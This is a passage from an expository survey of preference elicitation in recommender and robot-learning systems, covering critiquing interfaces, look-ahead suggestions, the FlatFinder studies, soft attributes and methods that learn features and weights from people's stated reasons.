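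People's wishes can also conflict. A shopper who asks for a high-resolution camera at a low price and gets the reply "nothing found" learns little about which wish to give up. SmartClient instead showed the options that satisfied the most wishes. Users also need to be able to take a wish back. In one of Pu and Chen's earlier studies, every participant changed at least one initial preference during the search. A learner that treats all past answers as equally valid, as the separability test does, could mistake such a change of mind for a missing feature.

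### People criticize what they can see

A system that stores every preference people mention still lacks the ones they don't mention. Viappiani and colleagues describe a shopper who wants a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The best matches all have 14-inch screens and weigh about 3 kilograms. The shopper sees no lighter laptops, so they may never mention weight and may buy a heavy one. Pu and Chen describe a traveller who has no opinion about stopovers until the system proposes changing planes at an airport the traveller dislikes.

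A property that never varies among the options stays hidden from both the person and the learner. A guest who sees only quiet hotels has no reason to mention noise, even in reply to a critique query.

Showing the best matches for the current model makes this worse, since the options with the highest scores tend to resemble each other. Several designers have therefore reserved some places on the screen for suggestions, which are options meant to prompt people to state more preferences.

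ATA suggested extremes, such as the first and last flight of the day. Among the seven listings, listing 6 is the extreme for distance, at two minutes from the university. But it costs 700 francs and is furnished, so it gives the student the false impression that living close by means giving up her other wishes. Pu and Chen make the same point with a camera that has four times the usual resolution, but also four times the weight and price. Seeing it could discourage a shopper from asking for better resolution. Extremes also take up a lot of space, because each attribute has two of them.

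A second approach is to suggest reasonably good options that differ as much as possible from the best match and from each other. Listing 5 is a poor suggestion even though it differs from listing 1 in every attribute and isn't very expensive, because the student can get each of those differences for less. Listing 3 is a cheaper unfurnished apartment, and listing 2 is a cheaper home 32 minutes away.

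### Showing options that are one preference away

Viappiani and colleagues propose the look-ahead principle. A good suggestion has a high chance of becoming the best option if the person states one more preference, though it is not the best under the preferences stated so far. They assume that people won't bother to state a preference unless they expect it to get them something better, and such a suggestion shows them what they would gain.

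The method needs to calculate this chance without knowing how much weight the new preference would have, so it uses a weaker condition than being the best. A listing qualifies if no other listing is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. When the student has mentioned only rent, listing 4 doesn't qualify because listings 1 and 2 are cheaper. It would qualify if a new preference ranked it above both of them and no lower than listing 3, which has the same rent.

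The calculation assumes a 50% chance that the student has an unstated preference about each of the other three attributes.

- **Furniture.** If she has a preference, she is equally likely to want a furnished or an unfurnished home. Listing 4 is unfurnished and the two cheaper ones are furnished, so the chance that the preference helps it is 0.5. Multiplying by the 50% chance that she has such a preference gives 0.25.
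- **Distance.** The method assumes that she has a limit somewhere between 2 and 32 minutes, with every value equally likely. Listing 4 is 5 minutes away and the nearer of the two cheaper homes is 17, so a maximum between 5 and 17 would favour listing 4. That range covers 12 of the 30 minutes, or 0.4. The method also allows for people who want to live further away than their limit, which halves the figure to 0.2. Multiplying by 50% gives 0.1.
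- **Type.** Listing 4 is a studio and the cheaper homes are rooms. The published example uses 0.5 here as well, which gives 0.25.

The chance that none of these preferences helps is 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.506. Listing 4 therefore has a 49.4% chance of qualifying. The chance is 45.1% for listing 3, 12.5% for listing 2 and 2.5% for listing 6. Listings 5 and 7 have no chance, because a cheaper home would satisfy any single new preference at least as well.

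The figure for type seems too high, because there are three types of home and the paper's rule for equally likely values gives one third, not one half. With that correction, listing 4 falls to about 43.8% and listing 3 to 39.1%, so the ranking stays the same. The assumption about distance is cautious for student housing, where hardly anyone wants a longer walk. A designer who assumed nobody does would double the chance for distance and put listing 4 further ahead.

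To fill several places on the screen, the system picks the best suggestion first, then keeps adding the option that most increases the chance that at least one suggestion will qualify.

Viappiani and colleagues first compared these strategies on simulated users who each had nine preferences. The system knew one of the nine at the start and showed five suggestions at a time. In a catalogue of 200 options, random suggestions uncovered 5% of the preferences, extremes 22% and diverse suggestions 54%. The probability method uncovered more than 90%. A much simpler version, which counts how many options are currently at least as good as each candidate, reached 86%.

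The simulation favours the look-ahead methods because the simulated users followed the rule these methods assume. They stated a hidden preference whenever it would make one of the suggestions the best option. The simulation shows which strategy works best if people behave this way, but the researchers needed real people to test whether they do.

### The FlatFinder studies

FlatFinder was a website where students searched a university's housing listings. It recorded ten attributes of each home, and students could rate the importance of each preference from 1 to 5. One version displayed the six best matches. The other replaced three of these with suggestions from the probability method.

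The first study recorded 63 people who used the public site in the winter of 2004–2005. Those who saw only matches added an average of 0.64 preferences after their first search, compared with 1.46 for those who also saw suggestions. Both groups started with a little over two preferences and went through about three rounds of changes, so the suggestions led people to state more preferences without making the search longer. The logs couldn't show whether the extra preferences led to better choices.

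Viappiani and colleagues ran a supervised study with 40 students. Each student searched with both versions of the tool, then went through all 100 homes to decide which was really the best. Accuracy is the proportion of students whose choice with the tool was also their final choice.

| | Accuracy after first search | Accuracy after second search |
|---|---|---|
| Group that received suggestions second | 0.45 (matches only) | 0.80 (with suggestions) |
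| Group that received suggestions first | 0.72 (with suggestions) | 0.67 (matches only) |

The rise from 0.45 to 0.80 is the paper's main result, but some of it could come from searching a second time. The other group also searched twice, and its accuracy fell slightly, which is some evidence against this explanation. But its members had less room to improve and could remember what they had learned from the suggestions.

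Comparing the first searches avoids this problem, because none of the students had practiced with the tool. Accuracy was 0.72 with suggestions and 0.45 without. The difference is large in practical terms, but with about 20 students in each group it could be due to chance.

The study gives some evidence that suggestions work by drawing out preferences. Students stated 5.8 preferences on average with suggestions and 4.8 without. Among students who missed their best option in the first search, 83% of those who stated more preferences in the second search then found it, compared with 45% of the others. But a statistical test did not confirm that the additional preferences accounted for the gain in accuracy. Viappiani and colleagues think the suggestions may also have led students to state better preferences. Some students may simply have seen their ideal home among the suggestions and chosen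 it.

When asked which version was more productive, 22 students chose the one that gave half the screen to suggestions, 13 chose the one that showed more matches instead, and 5 had no opinion.

### Who writes the critique

FlatFinder's users wrote their own critiques, but other systems offer ready-made critiques for the user to choose from. The tweaks in FindMe are a simple case, because the designer fixes the buttons in advance. *Dynamic Critiquing*, by Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues, presents a method that generates the choices from the products still available. After recommending a camera, for example, the system might offer "different manufacturer, lower resolution and cheaper". It finds such combinations by using an algorithm to search the catalogue for patterns that often occur together.

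Users learn from these compound critiques which trade-offs exist, and they move through the catalogue in larger steps. Pu and Chen cite a study in which the more frequent users of these critiques needed 6 rounds instead of 29. But those people chose to use them, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having tastes that matched the combinations on offer.

In *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, Chen and Pu (2006) compared the two approaches directly. Thirty-six people each used one system that generated the critiques and another in which they composed their own. They made more accurate decisions, with less mental effort and more confidence in the result, when they composed their own critiques. Chen and Pu attribute this mainly to the freedom to combine any attributes, since a list of ready-made critiques may not include the trade-off a particular person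 wants.

The system with user-written critiques also displayed several products at a time, while the other displayed one. Chen and Pu (2009), in *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems*, used three trials to examine both the number of products and the type of critique. Letting people choose which of several products to critique made their decisions more accurate, especially in the first round, and saved them effort later. Some of the advantage in the 2006 study may therefore have come from the number of products on the screen. Offering both suggested and user-written critiques worked best. People who could use either kind were more confident in their decisions and more willing to use the system again.

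Chen reports that 18 participants testing a combined system wrote their own critiques more often than they picked suggested ones. In a later test with 44 participants, a new version adapted its suggestions to each person's preferences, and people used the suggestions more often and finished sooner.

This suggests that a learner that asks for reasons should offer some possible reasons and a blank field. The list reminds people of criteria they might forget, and the field lets them give a reason the designer didn't expect. But a list can also steer people towards the answers it contains. These trials measured accuracy, effort and confidence, not whether the critiques reflected what people cared about beforehand.

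### Critiques in ordinary language

Even the "user-initiated" critiques in these systems use attributes that a designer has listed. A student could tell FlatFinder about the rent, the kitchen or the distance to the town centre, in any order and combination, but not that she wanted a quiet street. FlatFinder could bring out preferences about attributes it already had, but it could not add new attributes.

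Ordinary language doesn't have this limit, at least on the user's side. The idea is older than critiquing. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (2020) traces it to 1979, when Elaine Rich envisioned a computerized librarian that would ask people about their personality and tastes before suggesting a book. *Critiquing-based recommenders* (Chen and Pu, 2012) lists natural language as one of the field's three main branches, alongside system-suggested and user-initiated critiques.

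ExpertClerk, a 2001 system that Chen describes, comes especially close to a critique query. It imitates a shop assistant by asking a few questions and then presenting three contrasting products, with an explanation of how they differ. It might explain, for example, that one costs twice as much as the others because it is made of silk. The system then looks at which products the shopper likes or dislikes, and why. A typical answer is that one is too dark compared with the other two. The contrast helps the shopper notice the colour and helps the system interpret the answer, because "too dark" now means darker than two particular products.

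The Adaptive Place Advisor, a restaurant recommender from 2004, asked about one attribute at a time. According to Viappiani and colleagues, a user could answer the question, say the attribute didn't matter, or ask what the choices were. The program treated the answers as strict requirements, and when no restaurant met all of them, it could ask the user which one to relax. This made the conversation easy to follow, but the program chose the topics. If a system asks the student in the earlier example what type of home she wants, she may say "apartment" only because apartments are more likely to be unfurnished.

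Talking also takes more work than clicking. *Mixed Modality Interaction in Conversational Recommender Systems* notes that free language is more flexible but can be less efficient when people have to type their answers instead of choosing from a few options. A button works well for a critique like "cheaper", but a sentence is more useful when no button matches the person's reason.

Large language models have made it much easier for recommenders to interpret such sentences, and research has moved on to how well the models recommend. *USB-Rec* (2025) proposes a framework for improving how they recommend in conversation. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews research on what people think of conversational recommenders, both older designs and those built on language models.

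Developers can also test a recommender on simulated users, which is faster and cheaper than recruiting people. *RecUserSim* (2025) presents a simulator that aims to be realistic and diverse. Simulated users are convenient for checking whether a recommender interprets a critique correctly and responds to it, but they are less suitable for finding out which options lead people to think of new critiques. A simulated student given a list of wishes that includes "unfurnished" can state it as soon as they are asked whether there is anything else. A real student might answer "no" and think of it only after seeing an unfurnished studio near the university. A simulator would have to model this kind of forgetting to reproduce the FlatFinder result, and its designer would need data from real people to know how often it happens.

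The lesson of the seven listings also applies to a chatbot. The model can see earlier critiques in the conversation, but it may not apply all of them to every new suggestion. A developer can make the system more reliable by having the language model turn each critique into a stored constraint, while an ordinary search program ranks the options. The user can then inspect the stored constraints and remove one, as in SmartClient.

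A chatbot also chooses which attributes of an option to mention. If it describes three hotels by price and location, a guest can easily ask for something cheaper or more central, but has little reason to think about noise. RABBIT's users were in the same position when their description said only "product". A chatbot could apply the look-ahead principle by adding a fourth hotel that costs slightly more and describing it as the quiet one.

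## Turning a stated reason into a computable feature

Coactive critiquing assumes that an interface can turn a person's reply into a constraint that a program can evaluate. This is easy for "I prefer indoor activities during winter", because the planner already stores the season and the type of activity. It is harder when a car buyer says "I want a safe car", which names a feature without defining it. *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2010) points out that a parent may be thinking of airbags and child restraints, while someone who drives fast cars may mean brakes and roll bars. If the interface picks the wrong definition, the learner gains a feature the buyer doesn't care about and still lacks the one they do. The seller can't fix this by adding a "safe" column to the catalogue, because the column would apply the same definition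 to every buyer.

### A word with an unknown definition

Boutilier and colleagues let the buyer use the word and treat its definition as something to learn. The definition, c, is a yes-or-no rule over the catalogue's attributes, such as "has side airbags and strong brakes". If car x satisfies the rule, c(x) is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The buyer's utility is

u(x; w, c) = r(x; w) + w_b·c(x).

Here r is a linear utility over the catalogue's features, and w_b is the bonus for a car that the buyer considers safe. The system starts without knowing the weights or the buyer's definition of "safe". Besides comparison queries, it can use membership queries to ask whether the buyer considers a particular car safe.

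Each answer rules out some weights or definitions. The system doesn't estimate how likely the remaining ones are. Instead, it works out the most that the buyer could lose by accepting each car:

maximum regret of x = the largest value of u(x′; w, c) − u(x; w, c), over every remaining w and c and every other car x′.

The system then recommends the car with the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is zero, no other car would suit the buyer better, even if the buyer's exact definition of "safe" is still unknown.

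Checking every possibility would take too long. If a definition can require, forbid or ignore each of ten attributes, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, definitions, and each can be paired with infinitely many sets of weights. The program therefore keeps a short list of possibilities. It finds the car with the smallest maximum regret over that list, searches for the weights and definition that give that car the highest regret, and adds them to the list. It stops when the search finds no higher regret for the car than the list already gives.

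### "Is this car safe?" or "Which do you prefer?"

In an invented example, a dealer has four cars: a small and a large one with side airbags, and a small and a large one with strong brakes. In the system's model of the buyer, safety adds 4 to a car's value, but "safe" could mean having airbags or having strong brakes. A large car is worth between 6 less and 2 more than a small one.

The system recommends the small car with strong brakes, which ties with the other small car at a maximum regret of 6. In the worst case, the buyer means airbags by "safe" and likes large cars, so the large car with airbags would be 6 units better. The definition of "safe" accounts for 4 of those units and size for the other 2. Under Boutilier and colleagues' rule, the system asks about whichever contributes more, so it asks whether the buyer considers the recommended car safe.

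| Question | Answer | Maximum regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Is the small car with strong brakes safe? | Yes | 2 |
| | No | 2 |
| Do you prefer the small car with strong brakes or the large one with airbags? | Small | 4 |
| | Large | 2 |

The comparison can leave more uncertainty because a choice of the small car has two explanations. The buyer may want strong brakes, or they may want airbags but dislike large cars so much that they would rather go without them. In the second case, the small car with airbags would be 4 better than the one the system recommends.

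After either answer to the safety question, only the buyer's preference about size is uncertain. The system resolves this by asking the buyer to compare the small and large cars that have the right equipment. Comparing the two small cars first would have worked as well as asking about safety, since they differ only in equipment, but a real catalogue may not contain such a pair.

An ambiguous comparison can still be useful because the system records what the answer would imply in each case. If the chosen car is safe and the other isn't, the bonus helps to explain the choice. If both are safe or neither is, the bonus cancels out and the choice reflects the other features. A later answer about safety can show which case applies. Boutilier and colleagues also tried asking two safety questions with every comparison. This removed the ambiguity immediately, but it took three questions each time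 and reduced regret more slowly.

### Learning only as much as the choice requires

Learning the full definition before asking about anything else can waste questions. Suppose the first few answers show that "safe" requires side airbags, and no car in the buyer's price range has them. The rest of the definition then can't change the recommendation. Learning the preferences first can also waste questions, because without some idea of which cars are safe, the system can't determine when it has enough information to stop.

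Boutilier and colleagues tested their method on simulated users choosing among about 2,100 products with 20 yes-or-no attributes. Each user's definition could involve up to five of the attributes. The system halved its maximum regret in around 12 questions. Maximum regret is the loss under the least favourable weights and definition, so the users' actual loss fell much faster, to roughly 3% of the initial regret after 10 questions. On average, the system found the best product after about 35 questions, often well before it could prove that the product was the best.

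When definitions could involve ten attributes, the system needed about 100 questions to cut maximum regret to a sixth of its starting value. Methods designed to identify the exact definition did significantly worse. But a simpler method, which asked about safety whenever the definition contributed to the regret at all, did nearly as well as the rule in the example. Asking only about cars that matter to the decision therefore seems more important than the exact order of the questions.

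Few shoppers would answer 35 questions, though Boutilier and colleagues note that their randomly generated problems gave the system very little to start with. The simulated users also had a fixed definition and applied it without error, whereas a real buyer might call a car "fairly safe". The method works only if the catalogue's attributes can express the definition, and Boutilier and colleagues recommend other techniques for qualities such as a car's looks.

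### Teaching a feature by showing it

A person may be able to demonstrate a feature they would find hard to define. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, the person does this with feature traces, which are movements of the robot that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. For example, to teach a robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it outwards until the distance seems large enough. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

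Bobu and colleagues chose this kind of input because people are unreliable at giving exact numbers, such as "0.7 close to the laptop". The person only has to move the arm so that the feature keeps decreasing, and the robot can then compare any two positions along the way. A trace with 31 recorded positions, about the average in one of their experiments, provides 465 such comparisons, and ten traces provide 4,650.

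The robot uses these comparisons to train a small neural network, φ, that assigns a feature value to every position s. The robot applies the Bradley–Terry model to these feature values instead of utilities to get the probability P(s above s′) that s has a higher value than s′.

Training has two goals. The first is to make this probability high whenever s comes before s′ in a trace, by minimizing the sum of −log P(s above s′) over all such pairs. On its own, this would leave the traces on different scales. One could run from 5 down to 4 and another from 1 down to 0, although both start above the laptop. The second goal is therefore to give all the starting points the same value, and all the end points the same value. For each pair of starts and each pair of ends, training minimizes

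−log P(s above s′) − log P(s′ above s),

which is lowest when the two values are equal. If a trace starts where the feature is only half as strong as it can be, the person can say so. Finally, the robot rescales the finished feature so that its weight is comparable with the others.

Bobu and colleagues taught a robot arm six features this way and compared each with the true feature at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. With only four traces, the robot learned distance from the table and distance from the laptop well. The hardest feature penalized moving above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. The robot learned this feature's general shape but not its details.

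The researchers also had to choose the network's input for each feature, either the positions or the orientation of the robot's parts, because a network given both picked up accidental correlations between them. A robot that didn't know whether a person was teaching it about distance or tilt would have to work that out first. A spoken reason such as "keep it upright" doesn't define a function, but it could help by suggesting that the network should look at orientation.

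### Can beginners teach a feature?

Twelve people, all with a technical background, taught three features to a simulated arm, giving ten traces per feature. Their features were far more accurate than an untrained network's and not statistically significantly different from expert-taught ones. This doesn't show that beginners do as well as experts, since the study was small and Bobu and colleagues expected some decline. Several participants said they knew which movements they wanted to show but found them hard to make with a mouse.

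The researchers then used the beginners' features to learn a complete reward, but an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. The learned reward was closer to the true reward than one a neural network learned from expert demonstrations with the real arm. The advantage over the network was less clear when a robot had to learn every feature from beginners.

The participants also knew which feature to teach, because the researchers described it and showed them a picture. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away in annoyance would first have to work out what bothered them. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to demonstrate a feature as abstract as comfort.

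### Words that differ from person to person

A film recommender can't collect traces, and no rule about actors and release dates defines "thought-provoking". Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021), in *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, call such a property a soft attribute. People can sensibly say that one film has more of it than another, but no fact would settle the question for everyone.

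The study measured how much people differ on 60 soft attributes taken from real conversations about films. For each attribute, raters received one film they had seen and usually ten others, and sorted the others as having "less", "about the same" or "more" of the attribute than the first. This produced about 250,000 comparisons. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, agreement was 0.96 for "scary", 0.95 for "violent", 0.81 for "original" and 0.77 for "overrated".

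These scores make the disagreement look smaller than it was. Under the published formula, a pair of films scores 0.5 even when two raters give opposite answers, and most pairs with more than one rater had only two. A score of 0.77 therefore implies that people contradicted each other on nearly half the pairs, about as often as if they had guessed. For "scary", the figure is about 8%. A single computed feature could therefore serve most people for "scary" but would be almost useless for "overrated".

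Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, look for soft attributes inside a recommender trained only on ratings. Such a system gives each film a list of numbers and each user a list of weights, and predicts the user's rating from the weighted sum of the film's numbers. The numbers are unlabeled, but some combination of them may correspond to "violent".

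To find a direction v for "violent", the method compares films that users have tagged "violent" with other films that the same users have tagged, but not with that word. It looks for a v that makes v·φ(film) higher for the violent ones. This score can rank every film in the catalogue, including those that nobody has tagged. Because the method compares films only within each user's own tags, it allows for users who agree on which of two films is more violent but disagree on how violent a film must be to get the tag. The system can then estimate a personal threshold for each user.

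A word can also mean different things to different people. One person may use "funny" for slapstick and another for dry satire. For such words, the method sorts users into groups and finds a direction for each group. It then moves each user to the group whose direction best fits their tags, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In one test, Göpfert and colleagues replaced the tags "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" with a single tag, "monsters", so that each user meant only one of the three by it. A single direction ordered 72% of the test pairs correctly, and separate directions for each group raised this to 89%.

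They also compared the directions with judgments from Balog and colleagues' raters, using a correlation that is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

| What the system learned from | One meaning per word | Several meanings per word |
|---|---|---|
| Tags from other users | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| Direct comparisons by other raters | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Learning from direct comparisons helped a lot, although the two rows cover different sets of words. Part of the gain from allowing a word several meanings may come from how the test was done. At least for the directions learned from tags, the researchers gave each rater the meaning that best fitted that rater's answers, then scored it on those same answers. A recommender would have to guess a new user's meaning or ask about it. Göpfert and colleagues suggest asking questions such as which of two books is more thought-provoking.

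### What a direction can add

A direction of this kind usually doesn't supply a missing feature, because the score v·φ(film) is a weighted sum of numbers the recommender already has. A linear learner could reach the same rankings by adjusting its existing weights, but the direction makes this faster. When a user asks for something "less violent", the system can shift many weights at once in the right proportions, instead of inferring each change from further ratings.

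A weight on this score can't express a taste for a moderate amount of violence. Göpfert and colleagues therefore also search the inner layers of a neural recommender, where an attribute need not be a weighted sum of the final numbers. On real film tags, this raised accuracy only from about 80% to 82%.

The ratings must also contain some information about the attribute. As a check, the researchers added a tag for whether a film came out in an odd or even year, which presumably doesn't affect anyone's ratings. A single direction predicted the tag little better than chance. This eases concern about false discoveries, but a quality that matters to only one user would probably be just as hard to find.

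In simulations, critiques based on these directions steadily improved the recommendations. But in the test with real film data, each word had exactly the same meaning for the simulated users and the recommender, so the test couldn't reveal misunderstandings.

### Letting a language model write the feature

A language model has learned from text how people generally use words such as "quiet" and "safe", so it may need no tags or traces to turn a reason into a feature. It can write a program that computes the feature, or judge each option against the stated reason.

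A program takes little compute to run on thousands of options and gives the same answer every time, and the person can inspect it. If its formula is simple enough, a constraint solver can also use it to build new options. But a program can use only the data it was written to process. A language model that judges each option directly can use untidy evidence, such as a guest's review that mentions thin walls. However, the model has to read about every hotel, its scores may vary with the wording of the prompt, and a solver can't easily search for the best option when each score requires a call to the model.

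*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that writes programs from people's corrections. Suppose a robot carries coffee over a laptop and its owner types, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX first uses a language model to check whether the robot's existing features cover this complaint. If they don't, the model names a new feature, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code for it. FLEX then tries to identify the person's goal, and may broaden the feature to cover all electronics. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot learns the features' weights separately, from demonstrations.

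The researchers tested FLEX on seven simulated navigation problems, scoring the robot's behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. GPT-4o, the language model FLEX uses, scored between 0.64 and 0.99 when given a single prompt to rewrite the whole feature set. Breaking the job into steps seems to have made the results more dependable.

Twelve people then corrected a simulated robot arm in their own words. They rated FLEX significantly higher for understanding their intent than a method that only added features and one that only removed them from a long list. However, the researchers had assigned the participants' preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a lit candle away from paper. Most people would share these preferences, so a language model could guess them easily.

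According to the paper, FLEX handles widely shared preferences well but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. This is a serious limitation for critique queries, because unusual preferences are the ones a designer is most likely to have left out. Broadening a feature carries the same risk. An owner may want the robot to avoid the laptop because it belongs to a friend, but not care about the old phone beside it.

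### How often does the feature match the meaning?

Direct evidence on this is scarce. FLEX's scores show that the robot behaved well in the scenes tested, but it could have done so with a wrong feature, just as distance could stand in for quiet in the earlier hotel example. Participants' ratings of how well FLEX understood them are more direct evidence, but the researchers had chosen the preferences. A better test would be to have people judge new examples by their own meaning of a word, as Balog and colleagues' raters did, and compare their answers with the feature's values.

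A match can fail even when the system has picked out the right quantities. In an experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot. It correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and body height, but its formula penalized walking faster than one metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which was a mistake in the task. This is only one example, but a hotel feature could go wrong in the same way if "not too far from the centre" became a penalty for being too close.

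Leaving the translation to the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Masked IRL* (2025) reports that a reward model given the person's instruction only as an extra input can easily overfit to accidental patterns in the demonstrations. The paper also tests versions that use the instruction to mark which parts of the robot's data are relevant.

Newer language models than GPT-4o will probably write better code and make fewer errors like the one with the walking robot. But the word "safe" alone still won't show whether a particular buyer means airbags or brakes. To find out, a system could combine a language model with Boutilier and colleagues' questions. The model could write several definitions of "safe", and the system could ask the buyer about a car that is safe under some definitions but not others. With eight definitions, three answers would be enough if each ruled out half of those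 remaining. If the answers ruled out all eight, the system could ask the buyer to explain the word.

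## What a reason says about features the learner already has

When the traveller explains the swap from Central Park to the MoMA by saying "I prefer indoor activities during winter", the planner can learn that the traveller has this preference and that, on this occasion, it outweighed the museum's higher price. Coactive critiquing adds a feature for the preference but makes little use of the evidence about how much it matters, because the new feature's weight starts at zero and then changes by the same rule as every other weight. If the planner had already had the feature, the explanation would have changed nothing.

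The more a feature contributes to an improvement, the more often Teso and colleagues' simulated users name it, so their answers are evidence about their weights. A learner could infer the weights from these answers. Coactive critiquing doesn't, but other methods do, which makes a reason useful even when it names a feature the learner already has.

### What naming a feature implies about its weight

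Basu and colleagues assume that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference between two options, but sometimes name another. If the options differ by Δᵢ in feature i, the chance that a person names feature f is

P(f) = e^(β·w_f·|Δ_f|) / Σᵢ e^(β·wᵢ·|Δᵢ|).

As before, β measures how reliable the person is. The formula works for features the person wants more of. Price has a negative weight, so the formula would make people least likely to mention price when they care about it most. The learner then has to use the absolute value of w·Δ, as Basu and colleagues do when they estimate β from real answers.

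Suppose a passenger watches two simulated drives. Drive A is one unit faster than drive B and keeps one unit more distance from other cars. The learner considers three sets of weights equally likely, and β is 1. The passenger prefers drive A and names distance as the reason.

| Weights on speed and distance | Chance of preferring A | Probability after the choice | Chance of naming distance | Probability after the reason |
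|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 33% | 12% | 8% |
| 1 and 1 | 88% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 0 and 2 | 88% | 33% | 88% | 59% |

The learner learns nothing from the choice alone, because all three sets of weights predict it equally well. To use the reason, the learner multiplies the probability of each set by the chance that a passenger with those weights would give that reason, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Its average estimate of the weight on distance rises from 1 to about 1.5, and that of the weight on speed falls from 1 to about 0.5. The coactive update would have added 1 to both weights whatever reason the passenger gave.

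A reason is more informative when the named feature differs only a little between the options. If drive A were three units faster but still kept only one unit more distance, a passenger who named distance would raise the probability of the last set of weights to 87%.

The model treats the choice and the named feature as separate pieces of evidence, so a passenger can pick the wrong drive by mistake and still be right about which feature matters. Its drawback is that it ignores which option a feature favours. In the New York example, the higher price contributes −1.5 to the choice of the MoMA and "indoor in winter" contributes 2. Because the model uses only the size of each contribution, it gives a 38% chance that the traveller will name price as the reason for choosing the more expensive visit. Basu and colleagues mention a stricter version in which people name only features that favour the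 option they chose.

### Asking passengers about their driving preferences

Basu and colleagues tested the model on seven driving features. For each of 20 sets of true weights, a simulated passenger answered up to 40 queries. One learner asked only for comparisons, and the other also asked which feature was most responsible for each choice. After the same number of queries, the learner that asked about features gave the true weights a higher probability and planned drives with lower regret, whether or not the passengers made mistakes.

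To make the simulated mistakes realistic, the researchers first ran a pilot with a few real people. They estimated β for the comparisons alone, as a measure of how consistently people's choices matched their own weights. β was 1.6 when people only compared drives and 5.65 when they also named a feature. If one drive is better by 0.5, a person with the lower β picks it 69% of the time, and a person with the higher β picks it 94% of the time.

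The pilot can't show whether giving a reason makes people choose more carefully. Participants tended to think it did, and on average gave a rating of 6 out of 7 to the statement that feature questions improved their comparisons. But Basu and colleagues offer another explanation. The learner that asks about features tends to show drives that differ in only a few of them, because the answers are then more useful, and such drives are also easier to compare. Separating the two effects would take a test in which both groups compare the same drives and only one group names a feature.

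In the main study, ten students answered 20 queries of each type, then compared the resulting driving styles in ten new situations. They chose the style learned with feature questions 74% of the time. Each query with a feature question collected two answers, though, so the study doesn't show that a feature question is more useful than an extra comparison.

Researchers still use fixed lists of reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated robot's routes, with labels such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness" as reasons for preferring one route. A neural network learned to predict both the choices and the labels. With the learned reward, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained without human feedback. That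 comparison doesn't show how much the reasons helped beyond the choices alone.

### What a person leaves out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which of two options they prefer and which features mattered to the choice. The learner assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention was irrelevant to that comparison. Swapping that feature's values between the two options should then leave the preference unchanged, so the learner makes the swap and adds the new pair to its training data.

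In the paper's example, a person prefers an option with feature values (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, which might be a mushroom's poison content. The learner swaps the two options' values for the second feature and adds a preference for (0, 2) over (10, 1). With five unmentioned features, one answer can produce up to 31 new pairs, one for each combination of swaps.

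This method would fix the error in the New York example, where a single coactive update raised the price weight from −0.5 to 2.5. The traveller mentioned winter but not price. The learner can therefore add an imaginary preference for the MoMA at the park's price over the park at the MoMA's price. The real pair adds 3 to the price weight and the imaginary pair subtracts 3, while each adds 1 to the weight on "indoor in winter". The price weight ends up at −0.5 and the "indoor in winter" weight at 2, so the planner recommends the MoMA in January without favouring expensive tickets.

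Together, the swapped pairs require the named features to contribute more than all the unmentioned ones combined, which can be too strong a requirement. Suppose a hotel's quietness contributes 2 to a guest's choice, its lower price contributes 1.5 and its location contributes 1. If the guest says only "it's quiet", the learner will add a pair in which the guest prefers a quiet hotel with the worse price and location to a noisy one with the better price and location. The guest would actually reject the quiet hotel, because 2 − 1.5 − 1 is negative. The risk of this error is smaller when the question asks for every important feature, as Peng and colleagues' does, than when a critique query asks for a single reason.

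The full method also asks people for their preferences on individual features, such as which mushroom has the better colour. (*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses a similar question, asking in which of two situations a robot better respects one feature.) In simulations with six mushroom features, Peng and colleagues' learner needed fewer examples than one that used comparisons alone, with the largest advantage when only one feature mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 turned real people's descriptions into lists of relevant features.

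Thirty-six people then answered 30 mushroom queries each, with 12 people for each of three query types. Those who gave feature preferences and descriptions did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only compared mushrooms. People who gave feature preferences without descriptions did find the task harder. This is surprising, because they had less to do, and with groups of 12 it may be due to chance. The researchers had told participants how to score each mushroom, so the study tested whether people can communicate a known preference, not whether they know their own.

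*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reasons in free text. Suppose a robot's training data always shows a large red box beside a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. The robot can't learn from this data whether size or colour matters. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", a language model turns the sentence into a direction in the numerical space that represents the robot's movements. Training then makes differences along this direction account for the preference and keeps everything else roughly neutral. When the researchers changed the accidental patterns in the data, for example by swapping the colours, this method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the alternatives.

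### Naming what separates two examples

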